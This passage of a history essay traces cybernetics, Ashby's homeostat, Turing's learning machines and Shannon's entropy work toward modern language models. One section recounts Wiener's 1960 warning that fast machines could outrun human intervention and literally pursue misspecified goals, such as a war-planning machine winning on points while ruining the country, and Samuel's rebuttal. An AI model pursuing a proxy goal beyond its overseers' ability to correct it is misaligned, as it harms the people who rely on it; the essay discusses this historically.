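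A small case shows the method. Suppose a quantity fluctuates around zero, and a machine predicts its next value, x′, as a fixed multiple h of its present value, x. The mean squared error is then

average of (x′ − hx)² = average of x′² − 2h × (average of xx′) + h² × (average of x²)

If the average square is 1 and the average product of successive values is 0.8, the average squared error becomes 1 − 1.6h + h². Its minimum is 0.36, at h = 0.8. Predicting no change (h = 1) gives 0.40. If the instrument adds random noise with an average square of 0.25, the last term grows to 1.25h² and the minimum error rises to about 0.49. The best h falls to 0.64, because the prediction should rely less on the latest reading when readings are noisier.

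Wiener solved the general problem of predicting a continuous signal any distance ahead from its whole past. The same mathematics gives the best filter for separating a signal from noise. He was proud of having turned this part of engineering design from an art into a calculation. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published related results earlier. Wiener acknowledged this but said he had done much of his own work before anyone drew his attention to the Russian school, so his rediscovery was at least partly independent.

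The predictor never went into service. According to Wiener, the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for curved paths, though the theory proved useful for smoothing data and designing filters. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success", but he credits it with leading Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

### Negative feedback, gain and delay

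A human gunner usually pointed the gun, so Wiener and Bigelow also needed a mathematical description of how a person corrects their aim. They concluded that voluntary movement depends on negative feedback, in which the gap between the goal and the present state drives the next movement, which reduces that gap.

Suppose a ship is 16 degrees off course, and at each step its steering gear corrects a fraction k of the error. The fraction left over is 1 − k, so

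new error = (1 − k) × old error

| Step | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | −8 | −24 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | −54 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 81 |

With k = 0.5 the ship settles smoothly. With k = 1.5 it overshoots each time but still settles, and with k = 2.5 each correction makes the error larger. The error shrinks to zero for any k between 0 and 2, and k = 1 removes it in a single step.

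A larger k reduces the error that a constant disturbance causes. If a current pushes the ship 2 degrees off course at every step, the error settles at 2/k, which is 4 degrees for k = 0.5 and 2 degrees for k = 1. But a large k can also make the ship swing from side to side if the steering gear responds late. If the gear responds to the error from one step earlier, and the ship has been 16 degrees off course for two steps, then with k = 1 the error runs 0, −16, −16, 0, 16, 16 and repeats indefinitely. Engineers call this oscillation "hunting". With this delay, k must be below 1, which halves the range of workable values.

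Wiener and Bigelow suspected that human movement could fail in the same way. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, a friend of Wiener's, whether there was an illness in which a patient reaching for something overshoots and goes into uncontrollable oscillation. He immediately named purpose tremor, which doctors often found in patients with injuries to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Doctors also knew of the opposite failure. Some patients with syphilis of the nervous system lose the sense of where their limbs are. Their muscles work, but they cannot pick up a pencil without watching their hand, because the nervous system receives no signal of how far the hand still has to move.

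### The 1943 theory of purpose

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned these observations into a general account of purpose. They described behaviour only in terms of an object's inputs and outputs, so that the same terms would apply to animals and machines. They counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed at a goal. A torpedo that steers towards its target meets this definition. A clock does not, because its hands move towards no final state, even though people make clocks for a purpose.

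The most developed kind of purposeful behaviour involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be, so it predicts one path. A person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought people might differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

Scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of events by their goals, because it seemed to let a later event cause an earlier one. The feedback account avoids this problem. A torpedo turns left because its target is now to its left, and the future collision plays no part in the explanation. Purpose in this sense is compatible with determinism. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed reserving "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

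*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* states that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, yet it also includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Its example is a snake that sees a frog and strikes too fast to correct the movement by sight. The theory also has trouble with goals that do not exist, because they cannot send signals to guide behaviour. Someone who searches an empty drawer for matches receives no signals from any matches. One could reply that the person compares the drawer's contents with an idea of matches, but ideas are part of the internal organisation that the paper deliberately left out. A few years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor replied in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He called the essay "highly original and provocative" and remarked that it had gained an importance that was not obvious when it appeared.

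Wiener and Rosenblueth tested the physiological side of the idea in Mexico in 1946. They loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap made it contract rhythmically, and treated the loop of nerves and muscle as a feedback system that had begun to oscillate. From measurements of single impulses in the parts of the loop, they calculated a rhythm of about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly lay between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, but the calculation worked only when they used the logarithm of the impulse rate, and he wanted to repeat the experiments before publishing. The result was still a numerical prediction about a nervous system, which the McCulloch–Pitts calculus never produced.

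### Ashby's homeostat

An ordinary controller works only if its designer has chosen a suitable k. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine that could find suitable settings by itself. His homeostat of 1948 had four units, each with a magnet and a needle that could swing to either side of a central position. Currents from all four units, including the unit's own, pushed each magnet. In outline, the push on unit 1 was the weighted sum

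a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

where the x's are the positions of the four needles and the a's are settings that could be positive or negative. Under some settings the needles return to the centre after a disturbance. Under others they drive one another to the ends of their range. When a needle went too far, a stepping switch replaced some of the settings with new ones from a table of random numbers, and it continued to do so until the needles settled. Applied to the ship with k = 2.5, this method would let the error grow to some limit, draw a new k at random, and stop drawing once k fell between 0 and 2.

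Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An autopilot connected to the wing flaps the wrong way round makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing error would trigger new settings until one levelled the plane. Ashby then tested the machine with complications he had not thought of when he built it. In one test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable, changed its settings and became stable again. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

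Ashby argued that animals adapt in the same way. In an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, a rat on an electrified grid jumped, squealed and bit at the bars until it happened to press a pedal that stopped the shocks. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby saw the thrashing as a search through settings and the pedal press as the first stable setting.

The method also saves the designer much work. Ashby estimated that a conventional system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments, while his kind of system needs about six. But the machine has to do the searching itself. Ashby spoke about the homeostat at the Dartmouth workshop on 23 July 1956, and two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More, took notes. Grace Solomonoff reproduces parts of these notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in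 Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Ray Solomonoff noted that the machine had no memory of earlier solutions. If it adapted to situation A and then to situation B, it took as long to readapt to A as it had the first time. Trenchard More noted that the time it needed rose exponentially with the number of units.

The number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of units because every unit must have a suitable setting at the same time. Suppose that one setting in five is suitable for each unit, and that the machine changes all the settings whenever any is wrong. Four units then take 5⁴ = 625 attempts on average, and ten units take almost ten million. If each unit could keep a good setting while the others went on searching, ten units would need only about fifty. The homeostat also did not use the size or direction of its error, so it could detect a bad setting but not work out how to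 improve it. According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, John McCarthy, the workshop's main organiser, regarded speeding up the search as the only real problem. Ashby agreed, but had fewer ideas about how to do it.

Grey Walter, a neurologist in Bristol, built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises to show how simple nerve mechanisms could drive an animal's behaviour. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) describes them as probably the first autonomous mobile robots.

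Husbands and Holland also show that British cybernetics was at first largely independent of Wiener. The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the mind makes small-scale models of reality and uses them to predict events. Walter met the American group in 1946 and told a colleague that they thought much as Craik had, but "with much less sparkle and humour". In 1949 the neurologist John Bates founded the Ratio Club, a dining club to discuss such ideas, whose members included Ashby, Walter and Turing. Bates claimed to know about fifteen people who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book came out. Such claims are easy to make afterwards, but Craik's book, at least, appeared in the same year as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology".

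### The Macy conferences

In the United States, a small number of people connected the study of feedback with the study of nerve nets. McCulloch heard Rosenblueth present the theory of purpose at a meeting in New York in 1942. Pitts moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the autumn of 1943 to work with Wiener, who showed him vacuum tubes and explained that they were ideal for building Pitts's neuron circuits. The following winter Wiener and von Neumann invited engineers, physiologists and mathematicians to Princeton. The group found they had enough in common to want a shared vocabulary.

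From 1946 the Josiah Macy Foundation, which had also sponsored the New York meeting, paid for regular conferences on feedback. McCulloch chaired these two-day meetings of about twenty people. Participants included the Princeton group, psychologists, and the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Topics included gun turrets, the cerebellum, arms races, the pecking order of chickens and how a fielder catches a ball.

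At the last conference, in 1953, McCulloch summed up what he believed most of the group had agreed on. They had begun with feedback, and came to see that the information a feedback loop carries about the results of an action matters far more than the amount of energy it returns. The faint current from a thermostat can control a large furnace because it signals whether the room is too cold. That led the group to questions of coding, storage and computation. Wiener measured information in decisions between two equally likely alternatives, a unit equal to Shannon's bit. He recorded that he, Shannon and the statistician R. A. Fisher had reached the idea at about the same time. An all-or-none nerve impulse could be treated as one such decision, so the group discussed brains as Turing machines and described them with the calculus of McCulloch and Pitts.

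One of McCulloch's examples combines feedback with nerve nets. Psychiatrists at the conferences hoped to find a common scale for human desires, similar to price in economics. McCulloch replied that six neurons, arranged as three feedback loops that affect one another, are enough to make an animal prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single scale can describe such preferences, since A would have to rank both above and below C. He added that if chance determined the connections, such circular preferences would occur half the time.

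The participants sometimes found such extensions unconvincing. By McCulloch's account, they once grew so tired of far-fetched uses of feedback that they agreed to try to drop the subject for the rest of the conference. Bateson and Mead urged Wiener to devote himself to social problems, but he declined. His prediction theory requires long series of data from stable conditions, and he pointed out that combining steel industry statistics from before and after a major invention is of little use.

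In the early 1950s, as McCulloch was moving to MIT, Wiener broke off relations with him, Pitts and their younger colleagues. The usual explanations concern private matters and rest largely on recollections from decades later. At the final conference, McCulloch said only that he wished Wiener were still with them and that he understood Wiener to be "happily immersed" in relativity.

The break mattered most for Pitts. He had been extending a statistical method, which Wiener and Rosenblueth had developed for heart muscle, to networks of neurons with random connections. This was the most direct attempt to combine Wiener's statistics with nerve nets, and it depended on a collaboration that had now ended. The conferences ended soon afterwards, and researchers from the two sides of the subject lost their regular meeting place, but some personal links survived. Ray Solomonoff's list of those who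 came to Dartmouth in 1956 includes McCulloch, Ashby and Bigelow, as well as Oliver Selfridge, who had worked on the mathematics of heart flutter for Wiener.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

By 1960 Wiener was worried about how machines might carry out the purposes people gave them. A checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had learned to beat him after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took this as proof that a machine could escape the full control of its maker. He rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

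The first part of Wiener's argument is about delay. People control a machine by observing what it does and intervening, which is itself a feedback loop. If the machine works much faster than they do, they may not understand the problem, or know to switch the machine off, until the damage is done. Wiener compared them to patients who have healthy muscles but fall over because they cannot feel the position of their legs.

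The second part is about the goal. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody wants. A machine that plans wars would have to learn from war games, because there could never be enough real wars to train it. If the scoring rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

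Samuel answered in the same journal, *Science*, that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his reply. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote, and it has no will of its own. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

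Samuel's argument is a good answer to part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, and nothing in a checkers program supports that comparison. But Wiener's bottle factory example doesn't depend on the machine having a will. The factory goes wrong because the machine follows its instructions, as Samuel said machines do. Samuel's rules for deriving further intentions also allow results that the programmer did not foresee. His program adjusted the importance it gave to features of the board, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and nobody had chosen the final values.

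Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier, more cheerful article by Wiener, and described Wiener's later concern as almost paranoid and his fears as "largely unjustified". The computers of 1981 had indeed done little harm of this kind, but few of them learned, and hardly any acted without supervision. A much later post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, points out how closely that paper matches the forum's own discussions of the risks of AI. This resemblance, noticed in hindsight, does not show that those discussions began with Wiener.

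### Influence and resemblance

Historians have judged cybernetics differently, partly because they studied different people. Steve Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991) covers the Macy conferences and their social scientists, and stresses how much post-war American politics shaped which ideas they took up. Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) describes a would-be universal science that was briefly fashionable and then broke up, while its language of information spread widely. Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) studies Ashby, Walter and other British figures, and finds a livelier and more experimental tradition than the usual picture of a grim military science suggests. Pickering values their machines as models for a different way of doing science, so it matters little to him whether they led to anything in computing. Kline's account seems to fit American AI best.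 McCarthy avoided the word "cybernetics" when he named the new field, but several cybernetic ideas carried on in it.

Control theory is the clearest of these, and control engineers later contributed to the mathematics of backpropagation. Wiener does not deserve all the credit for this. He named James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, the devices that regulate the speed of steam engines, as the first important work on feedback, and engineers could learn control theory from their own textbooks without reading any cybernetics. Wiener's circle contributed more to the shared vocabulary. He observed with some amusement that computer engineers who met his group soon picked up the terms of physiologists and psychologists.

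Error-driven adjustment is harder to trace because feedback and learning use errors differently. The steering gear in the earlier example uses its error to move the ship, but k stays the same however often the gear fails. In a learning machine, the error changes k itself. Wiener's prediction theory is closer to learning because it uses past data to find the best settings, but in the original version a mathematician has to calculate them. In the preface to his 1961 edition, Wiener suggested that a machine could collect the statistics and improve its own predictions. The least-mean-squares rule, which engineers published in 1960, does something similar by adjusting the settings slightly after each error.

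The same preface describes a machine that learns to imitate another one. The engineer feeds the same random noise into an unknown device, the "black box", and into several known ones, the "white boxes". Multiplying the black box's output by a white box's output, and averaging over time, shows how much weight that white box should have. For example, suppose the black box's output is 3u + 2v, where u and v are the outputs of two white boxes. If u² averages 1 and uv averages 0, then the average of (3u + 2v) × u is 3, which is the correct weight for u. Feedback can set all the weights automatically, until the combined white boxes behave like the black box even if they are built differently inside. Training a neural network on examples has the same aim, but Wiener's method depends on noise and on white boxes with convenient statistical properties. Wiener went on to describe Samuel's checkers program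 in similar terms. This shows that he had read Samuel, but it is not evidence that Samuel had learned the method from him.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring a reward, resembles the homeostat, which also worked by trial and selection. People sometimes call reinforcement learning a descendant of cybernetics, but the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, traces it mainly to the psychology of trial-and-error learning and to optimal control, the branch of control theory that looks for the best sequence of actions. Optimal control is at least related to Wiener's work. The psychology of trial-and-error learning is older than cybernetics, and Ashby drew on it too. He quoted at length from the biologist Herbert Jennings, who had watched a single-celled pond animal try one response after another to a cloud of irritating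 particles until it let go of its support and swam away.

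## Turing and Shannon on learning, prediction and search

Turing shared Ashby's interest in machines that model the brain, but he wanted to build the models as computer programs. While designing the Automatic Computing Engine at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he wrote to Ashby that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in practical computing. He explained that his machine could model any other machine if given suitable instructions. *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996) quotes from the letter.

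Turing had already talked about thinking machines with Shannon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, the war had made him a top-level figure in Anglo-American liaison. Early in 1943 he spent some weeks at Bell Laboratories in New York, where Shannon worked. According to Andrew Hodges's biography, secrecy meant the two men could not discuss cryptography, so over tea they discussed whether a machine could think. It is hard to say what either learned from the other. In his later paper on chess, Shannon thanks three colleagues and does not mention Turing.

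### Unorganised machines

In the summer of 1948 Turing wrote a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, for the laboratory. Copeland and Proudfoot think he was probably the first person to consider building computers from neuron-like units connected largely at random. He called these networks "unorganised machines".

The simplest kind, the A-type, consists of units that are each in state 0 or 1. Each unit takes its inputs from two randomly chosen units, and a central clock synchronizes them all. If the inputs were x and y at one moment, the unit's state at the next is 1 − xy, which is 0 when both inputs were 1 and otherwise 1. This function is NAND, short for "not and". A NAND A gives NOT A, NOT (A NAND B) gives A AND B, and NOT and AND are enough to build every other logical function. A NAND unit switches on when both its inputs are off, so it can compute NOT without the constantly firing source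 that a McCulloch–Pitts net needs.

Turing's second kind, the B-type, puts a switch on every connection. The switch is a small circuit of the same units, which stays in one of two settings until a teacher changes it. In the "on" setting it passes on the opposite of the signal it receives. In the "off" setting it outputs 1 whatever it receives, and a constant 1 has no influence on a NAND unit, whose state then depends only on its other input. By turning switches on and off, a teacher can cut a useful circuit out of a random tangle. A unit with inputs from A and B can compute four things:

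| Switch on A's connection | Switch on B's connection | The unit computes |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | A OR B |
| on | off | A |
| off | on | B |
| off | off | always 0 |

Turing claimed, without giving the proof, that a large enough B-type with suitable settings could do any required job, and could even act as a universal Turing machine with limited storage. Copeland and Proudfoot find the claim false as stated, and suggest trying to build "exactly one of A and B" to see why. That function has to switch off when the second input comes on. None of the four functions in the table ever switches off because an input has switched on, so no combination of them does either. Putting two switches in a row on each connection solves the problem, because the second inversion cancels the first.

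More seriously, Turing had no procedure for finding the right settings. He looked for one with a third kind of machine, the P-type, which is a Turing machine without a tape rather than a network. Its table of rules is partly blank, and it has two extra input lines, one for pleasure and one for pain. When the machine reaches a blank, it fills it with a random, provisional entry. A pleasure signal makes all provisional entries permanent, and a pain signal erases them.

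Copeland and Proudfoot give a small example with five states. In each state the machine performs an action, A or B. It then doubles the number of the state, adds the digit in the table (0 or 1), divides by 5 and takes the remainder as its next state. Suppose it starts in state 2, where the action is B and the digit is 0. It moves to state 4 and performs A, but the table has no digit for that state, so the machine picks one at random. If it picks 0, it moves to state 3, performs B, and a provisional 1 in the table returns it to state 2. It will then repeat B, A, B indefinitely. If it picks 1, it stays in state 4 and performs A forever. A teacher who wants the first pattern can punish the second, and the machine will pick again. But the punishment also erases the provisional digit in state 3, which had nothing to do with the failure.

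Turing trained one such machine, on paper and with a tape added, until it was universal. The training demanded so much intelligence from the teacher that he called the method "perhaps a little disappointing". Copeland and Proudfoot attribute later successes to weights or adjustable thresholds, which training can change by small amounts. Turing's switches allow only all-or-nothing changes. He did foresee how such research would proceed, with both the network and a "teaching policy" programmed into a computer. He wanted to let the program run and check on it occasionally, like an inspector of schools. Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran the first computer simulation of a small trainable network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1954, the year Turing died.

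They and their successors did not get the idea from Turing. The report first appeared in print in 1968, in an edited collection, and attracted little discussion even then. Copeland and Proudfoot find no sign of it in the work of Donald Hebb or Frank Rosenblatt, who shaped the American study of learning networks, or in that of the British researchers who built neuron-like machines in the 1950s. Later researchers therefore rediscovered trainable random networks independently. It is less clear who influenced Turing. He had read von Neumann's EDVAC report, which cites McCulloch and Pitts, and Wiener visited him in 1947, but he did not refer to McCulloch and Pitts in 1948. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him calling McCulloch a charlatan.

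### The imitation game and the child machine

Turing's first published work on machine intelligence was *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), an article in the philosophy journal *Mind*. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* recommends reading it as the successor to his 1948 report and a 1947 talk. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator communicates by teleprinter with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In a later version of the question, a man takes the woman's part.

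Typed conversation lets the interrogator test almost any ability, from writing sonnets to solving chess problems, without considering looks or voice. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and then answers 105,621, which is 100 too low, an error presumably meant to look human.

Turing considered the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because of his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in its own way and still fail because it is bad at imitating people. Turing thought this a very strong objection, but one that would not matter if a machine could play the game well. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage for 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than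 a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

Writing the program was the hard part. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He proposed instead to write a program that simulated a child's mind, and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Experimenters would try one child machine after another, in a process that resembled evolution but could be faster, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

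Turing saw that punishment and reward could be only part of this education, because such signals carry very little information. He gave the example of a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would be very sore by the end. Machines would also need "unemotional" channels, such as orders in a symbolic language. Turing reported having taught one child machine a few things by an unorthodox method, and Copeland and Proudfoot identify the machine as a P-type.

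Turing also allowed for a different kind of child machine, with a complete system of logic built in. From "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", it would derive the order to do its homework and carry it out. But logic permits a great many steps at every stage, and the choice among them distinguishes a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. The teacher could supply some rules for choosing, and the machine could learn others from its own experience.

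Turing also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought that random trials would often do better than systematic ones. He illustrated the two methods with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. This is a poor example for his argument because the puzzle has only one solution, 81. A systematic search from 51 upwards reaches it on the 31st attempt, while random guessing takes about 150 attempts on average. Turing's argument depends on there being many solutions, as he believed there are in learning.

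Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", ten years before Wiener and Samuel argued about whether machines can escape their makers' control. He found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. He did not know whether to start by teaching a machine an abstract activity such as chess or by giving it good sense organs and teaching it English, and he thought researchers should try both. Shannon wrote about both chess and English within a few years, though his work on English involved no sense organs or teaching.

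### Entropy

Shannon's work on English grew out of the telephone company's basic problem of reproducing at one place a message selected at another. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treats the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering. The equipment has to work for every message a sender might select, so its design depends on how many messages are possible and how probable each one is.

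An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8, so rarer events carry more. The entropy of a source is the average over everything it can produce:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For a fair coin, H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, heads carries only 0.152 bits and tails 3.322, so

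H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits.

A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Entropy sets the limit on compression. A good enough code can record a million tosses of the biased coin in about 470,000 binary digits, and no code can reliably do better.

Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three reasonable requirements. H must change smoothly with the probabilities, it must grow with the number of equally likely options, and it must not depend on whether a choice is made in one stage or two. For example, a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be made in two stages. A fair coin toss (1 bit) decides between the first option and the other two. Half the time, a second choice is then needed between those two, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits). The total is 1 + 0.46 = 1.46 bits, the same as the formula gives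 for all three options at once. Shannon thought the proof dispensable, since the real justification of the definition lay in its consequences. Physicists already used the formula in statistical mechanics, where they called the quantity entropy.

### Imitations of English

Written English is far from random. E is more common than Q, and TH more common than XP. To show how much of the language such facts capture, Shannon produced a series of imitations, each using more of the statistics than the last:

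| What the imitation takes into account | Beginning of Shannon's sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 26 letters and the space, all equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| Frequency of each letter | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL |
| Frequency of pairs of letters | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE ST BE |
| Frequency of groups of three letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS |
| Frequency of each word | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT OR |
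| Frequency of pairs of words | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

Shannon needed only a book to produce most of these samples. To imitate the letter pairs of English, he opened the book at random and wrote down a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he found that letter, and wrote down the one after it. He repeated this with each new letter. Pairs that were common in the book came up more often in his search, so he didn't need a table of frequencies.

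Each sample looks reasonable over about twice the range that its statistics cover. Shannon would have liked to go further, but found that the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage". Twenty-seven symbols form 729 possible pairs and over half a million groups of four, and a vocabulary of about 9,000 words allows some 80 million pairs. Most of those word pairs never occur in any one book, so counting cannot distinguish impossible pairs from rare ones.

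Shannon estimated that English is about 50 per cent redundant, meaning that the structure of the language determines half of what people write. One of his methods was to delete letters from a text and see whether a reader could restore them. The reader could use everything they knew about English, including what no statistical table contained. Shannon soon turned this method into a proper experiment.

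### Guessing the next letter

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes an experiment in which a person guessed an unfamiliar text one letter at a time and was told the correct letter after each guess. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

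Good prediction is also a method of compression. Suppose someone guesses a text letter by letter, writing a dash for each correct guess and the actual letter for each wrong one. The result contains as much information as the original, because an identical twin who thinks in exactly the same way could make the same guesses, fill in the dashes and copy the other letters. Machines at both ends of a communication line could do the same if they used the same rules of prediction.

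To measure the entropy, Shannon had the subject keep guessing each symbol until he got it right, and recorded the number of guesses. In one text of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight symbols took more than five guesses. The main experiment used 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and the subject knew between 0 and 14 of the letters before the one he was guessing. A further test gave the subject the preceding 100 letters.

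The guess counts put the entropy between two limits. For example, if the first guess is right 80 per cent of the time and the second is always right otherwise, the entropy could be as high as 0.72 bits per letter or as low as 0.4. It is 0.72 if every letter is the same 80–20 choice, and 0.4 if the subject is certain of 60 per cent of the letters and undecided between two equally likely ones for the other 40 per cent. Shannon's experiment gave limits of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when 100 letters were known, compared with about 4.7 bits for letters chosen at random. He concluded that long stretches of ordinary literary English carry about one bit per letter and are roughly 75 per cent redundant.

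The figures are rough. In theory the limits can never rise as the subject learns more of the text, yet the upper limit rose from 2.2 bits with five letters known to 2.8 with six. Shannon attributed such irregularities to the small samples. He had also proved the lower limit only for a perfect predictor, though rough calculations persuaded him that it held for people too. His estimate helps quantify Turing's worry about teaching by punishment. If each signal carries at most one bit, a pupil with a perfect command of English would need about a hundred signals to learn a hundred letters of verse, and a pupil who knew no English would need about 470.

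### From entropy to language models

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Its usual training measure, or loss, is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. If the model gave that token a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. If training raises the probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit. (Programs normally use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

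If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the average loss is

H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q

This loss is never smaller than the entropy, and equals it only when the model's probabilities are correct. For the coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, a model that gives heads a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 1 bit per toss, and one that gives it 90 per cent has the minimum of 0.47. A model that gives it 99 per cent has a loss of 0.68, because each of the occasional tails adds so much to the total. Too little confidence and too much therefore both increase the loss.

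Shannon's influence on this practice is well documented and came through speech recognition. Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin trace it in the 2025 draft of their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Many linguists lost interest in statistical models after Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s that they could not account for grammar. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, drawing on Shannon, used counts of short word sequences to judge which of several similar-sounding sentences a speaker had probably said. James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University developed the same technique independently, drawing on Leonard Baum's formerly secret work on related mathematics. The term "language model" comes from the IBM group.

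In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM returned to Shannon's question, citing his guessing experiment. They measured the cross-entropy of a model based on groups of three words and concluded that printed English has an entropy of at most 1.75 bits per character. Shannon's human subject had done better, though on a different text. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues kept the task of predicting the next word but replaced the table of counts used in such models with a neural network, which can give sensible probabilities to word sequences absent from its training data. Jurafsky and Martin describe training today's large language models as lowering the cross-entropy of next-token predictions.

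Other parts of the resemblance appear only in hindsight. Shannon's predictors were people with dictionaries and frequency tables, and his papers on English contain no method for improving a predictor after a mistake. He wanted to measure the language so that it could be transmitted efficiently. The papers do not include the idea that a machine might acquire other abilities by getting better at prediction.

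### Chess by search

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) admitted that computer chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would act as a "wedge" for other problems, including translation, logical deduction and orchestrating a melody. Chess was a good place to start because it has exact rules and a definite goal, and most people thought that playing it well required thinking.

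In principle, a machine could play chess perfectly by following every possible game to its end and then reasoning backwards. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10¹²⁰. Shannon wrote that a machine examining a million games a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though these figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

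A practical program has to stop searching early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's evaluation function counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has an extra knight but Black has an extra pawn, and White has one more badly placed pawn and five more legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 in White's favour. The king counts 200, so nothing can make up for its loss.

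The program then assumes that each side will choose its best move, so White picks the move with the highest score after Black's most damaging reply. This is the minimax rule:

choose the White move i that maximises the minimum, over Black's replies j, of f(i, j)

where f is the evaluation of the resulting position. A tree with one move for each side, using invented scores, shows how it works:

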